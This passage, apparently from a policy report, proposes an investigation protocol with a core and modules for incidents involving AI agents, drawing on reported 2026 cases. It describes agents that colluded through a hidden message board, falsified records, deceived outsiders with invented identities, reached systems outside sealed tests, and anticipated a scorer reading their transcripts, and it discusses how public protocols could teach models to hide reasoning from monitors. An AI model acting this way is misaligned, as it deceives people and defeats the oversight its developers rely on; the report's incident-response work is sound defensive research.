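The paper's advice on records was more useful in this case than its list of causes. It recommends saving the state of every tool. OpenAI's agents had built their message board inside a software tool, so a company that followed this advice would have preserved the board even without knowing that agents could communicate through it.

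This test benefits from hindsight, because its questions came from the incidents. It is also a little unfair to the framework, because Ezell and colleagues designed it to identify causes and expected it to need new entries.

METR's list of questions allows a cleaner test, because METR published it on 28 July, the day AISI detected its own incident, and could not have known about that incident when it wrote the list. The list's fit with the Hugging Face attack proves little, since OpenAI's disclosure came a week earlier. The list covers deception and collusion between agents, and both occurred in AISI's incident. It leaves out how the test design contributed, which AISI discusses at length. OpenAI had also asked for that question, so it belongs in any general template.

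### A core and modules

These results favour a protocol with a short core for every incident and separate modules for particular types. The core would cover the models and their instructions, the sequence of events, and whether the agents communicated. Investigators would also examine whether the records are trustworthy, how the set-up contributed, who could have intervened, and whether similar cases exist. They could begin the core before they knew the type of incident. The modules below are a proposal based on the cases of 2026.

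| Module | When it starts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Action outside a test | An agent under test contacts a system outside its task | The source of the access; reruns that vary realism, permission and a way to quit |
| Several agents | One agent uses something that another left behind | Copies of shared systems; a search for other channels |
| Falsified records | A transcript disagrees with another log | A comparison with logs the agents could not reach; a different model as analyst |
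| Deception of people | An agent contacts someone who is not part of the test | Copies of its accounts and messages before anyone removes them; interviews with the people it contacted |
| Harm in ordinary use | A customer reports damage | The customer's own records; the exact text the agent was working from |
| Hijacking or misuse | An outsider's instructions appear in the records | The source of the instructions; reruns without them |
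| Capability jump | A result crosses the preset threshold | Sealed tasks; old and new models on the same setup |

Incidents will often need more than one module. The AISI incident would have triggered the first, second and fourth modules, and the Hugging Face attack would have triggered the first three. If no module fits, investigators can continue with the core while they write a new one.

The table also shows where preparation is likely to be wasted. A module on deceiving people would have seemed speculative in June, but AISI needed it in July. Other modules may never be used. The core would be useful in nearly every case, so a team with little money should write it first, then add modules for the types of incident that have already occurred.

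A protocol with modules also needs a rule for amendments. For each question they add, investigators should record the date, the reason and what evidence they had already seen. Readers can then tell which findings came from testing a prediction and which came from exploring the data. Dropping a planned analysis should be harder than adding a question. The report should list every planned analysis that investigators dropped and explain why, because they could otherwise quietly leave out inconvenient results.

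Drills would show whether the core is general enough. AISI's incident would make a good exercise because it became clear in stages. The organisers would first give the team only the security alert about unusual data leaving a test system, then reveal the malicious code, the invented identities, and the messages between agents, in that order. They could measure how long the team took to secure the records and count the questions it had to add. Someone who did not write the protocol should choose the scenario, because authors will tend to pick incidents that their plan already covers.

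### Where templates can mislead

A template can lead investigators to look only for incidents like the last one. Anthropic's search in July is a mild example. Its staff looked for cases like OpenAI's, in which a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. Anthropic then encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Such a review would not have found AISI's case, because AISI had allowed internet access. A search for what agents did to outsiders, regardless of how the agents reached them, would cover both cases.

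Investigators can also settle too early on the cause that a template leads them to expect. As a precaution, a second person can read a sample of the evidence without seeing the template or the company's first account, and write down a rival explanation. This takes a few days of work, and the protocol can require it before anyone publishes a claim about motives.

A false sense of readiness may be harder to prevent, because an approved document looks like protection even if nobody follows it. AISI had published guidelines on isolating tests, yet this was its only evaluation without detailed network controls. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. Its security team still contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

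In the Kimi K3 case, Frontier Security used AISI's free testing software and described the open connection as a leak in it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, AISI called the claims inaccurate and said users are responsible for configuring the software, for which it provides detailed guidance. A shared investigation template could fail in the same way if an organisation downloads it but never secures the records and access it requires.

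Most of the upkeep would go into the modules. The core questions are unlikely to change much with each new model, but the reenactment scenarios, classifiers and assumptions about what agents can do will change. Each module could expire after a set period, perhaps six months, unless someone tests it on a current model and approves it again. If nobody renewed it, investigators would at least see that it was out of date. A major new model or a serious incident at any developer should also prompt a review.

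An AI model under investigation may have read the study plan, a problem that medical researchers never had. It could come across a published protocol in its training data or find it online during a task. In a similar case, OpenAI's agents expected a scorer to check their transcripts because they had read the paper describing their test.

The models did not try to alter their chains of thought, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read them. A public protocol that names the chain of thought as the main evidence might teach later models to be more careful about what they write there. Developers could filter protocols out of their training data, but that would not stop an agent with internet access from looking one up.

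Much of this information is already public, including METR's account of its methods and the Mythos 5 transcript, so keeping the core of the protocol secret would achieve little. Secrecy is more useful for the hidden test cases, the exact search terms and the reenactment scenarios. The protocol's writers could keep those files offline and publish only a hash of each, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing a file would almost certainly change its hash, so once the files were released after an investigation, readers could check that nobody had altered them. Outside researchers could not look for mistakes in the sealed files until then, so at least one independent reviewer should see them before they are needed.
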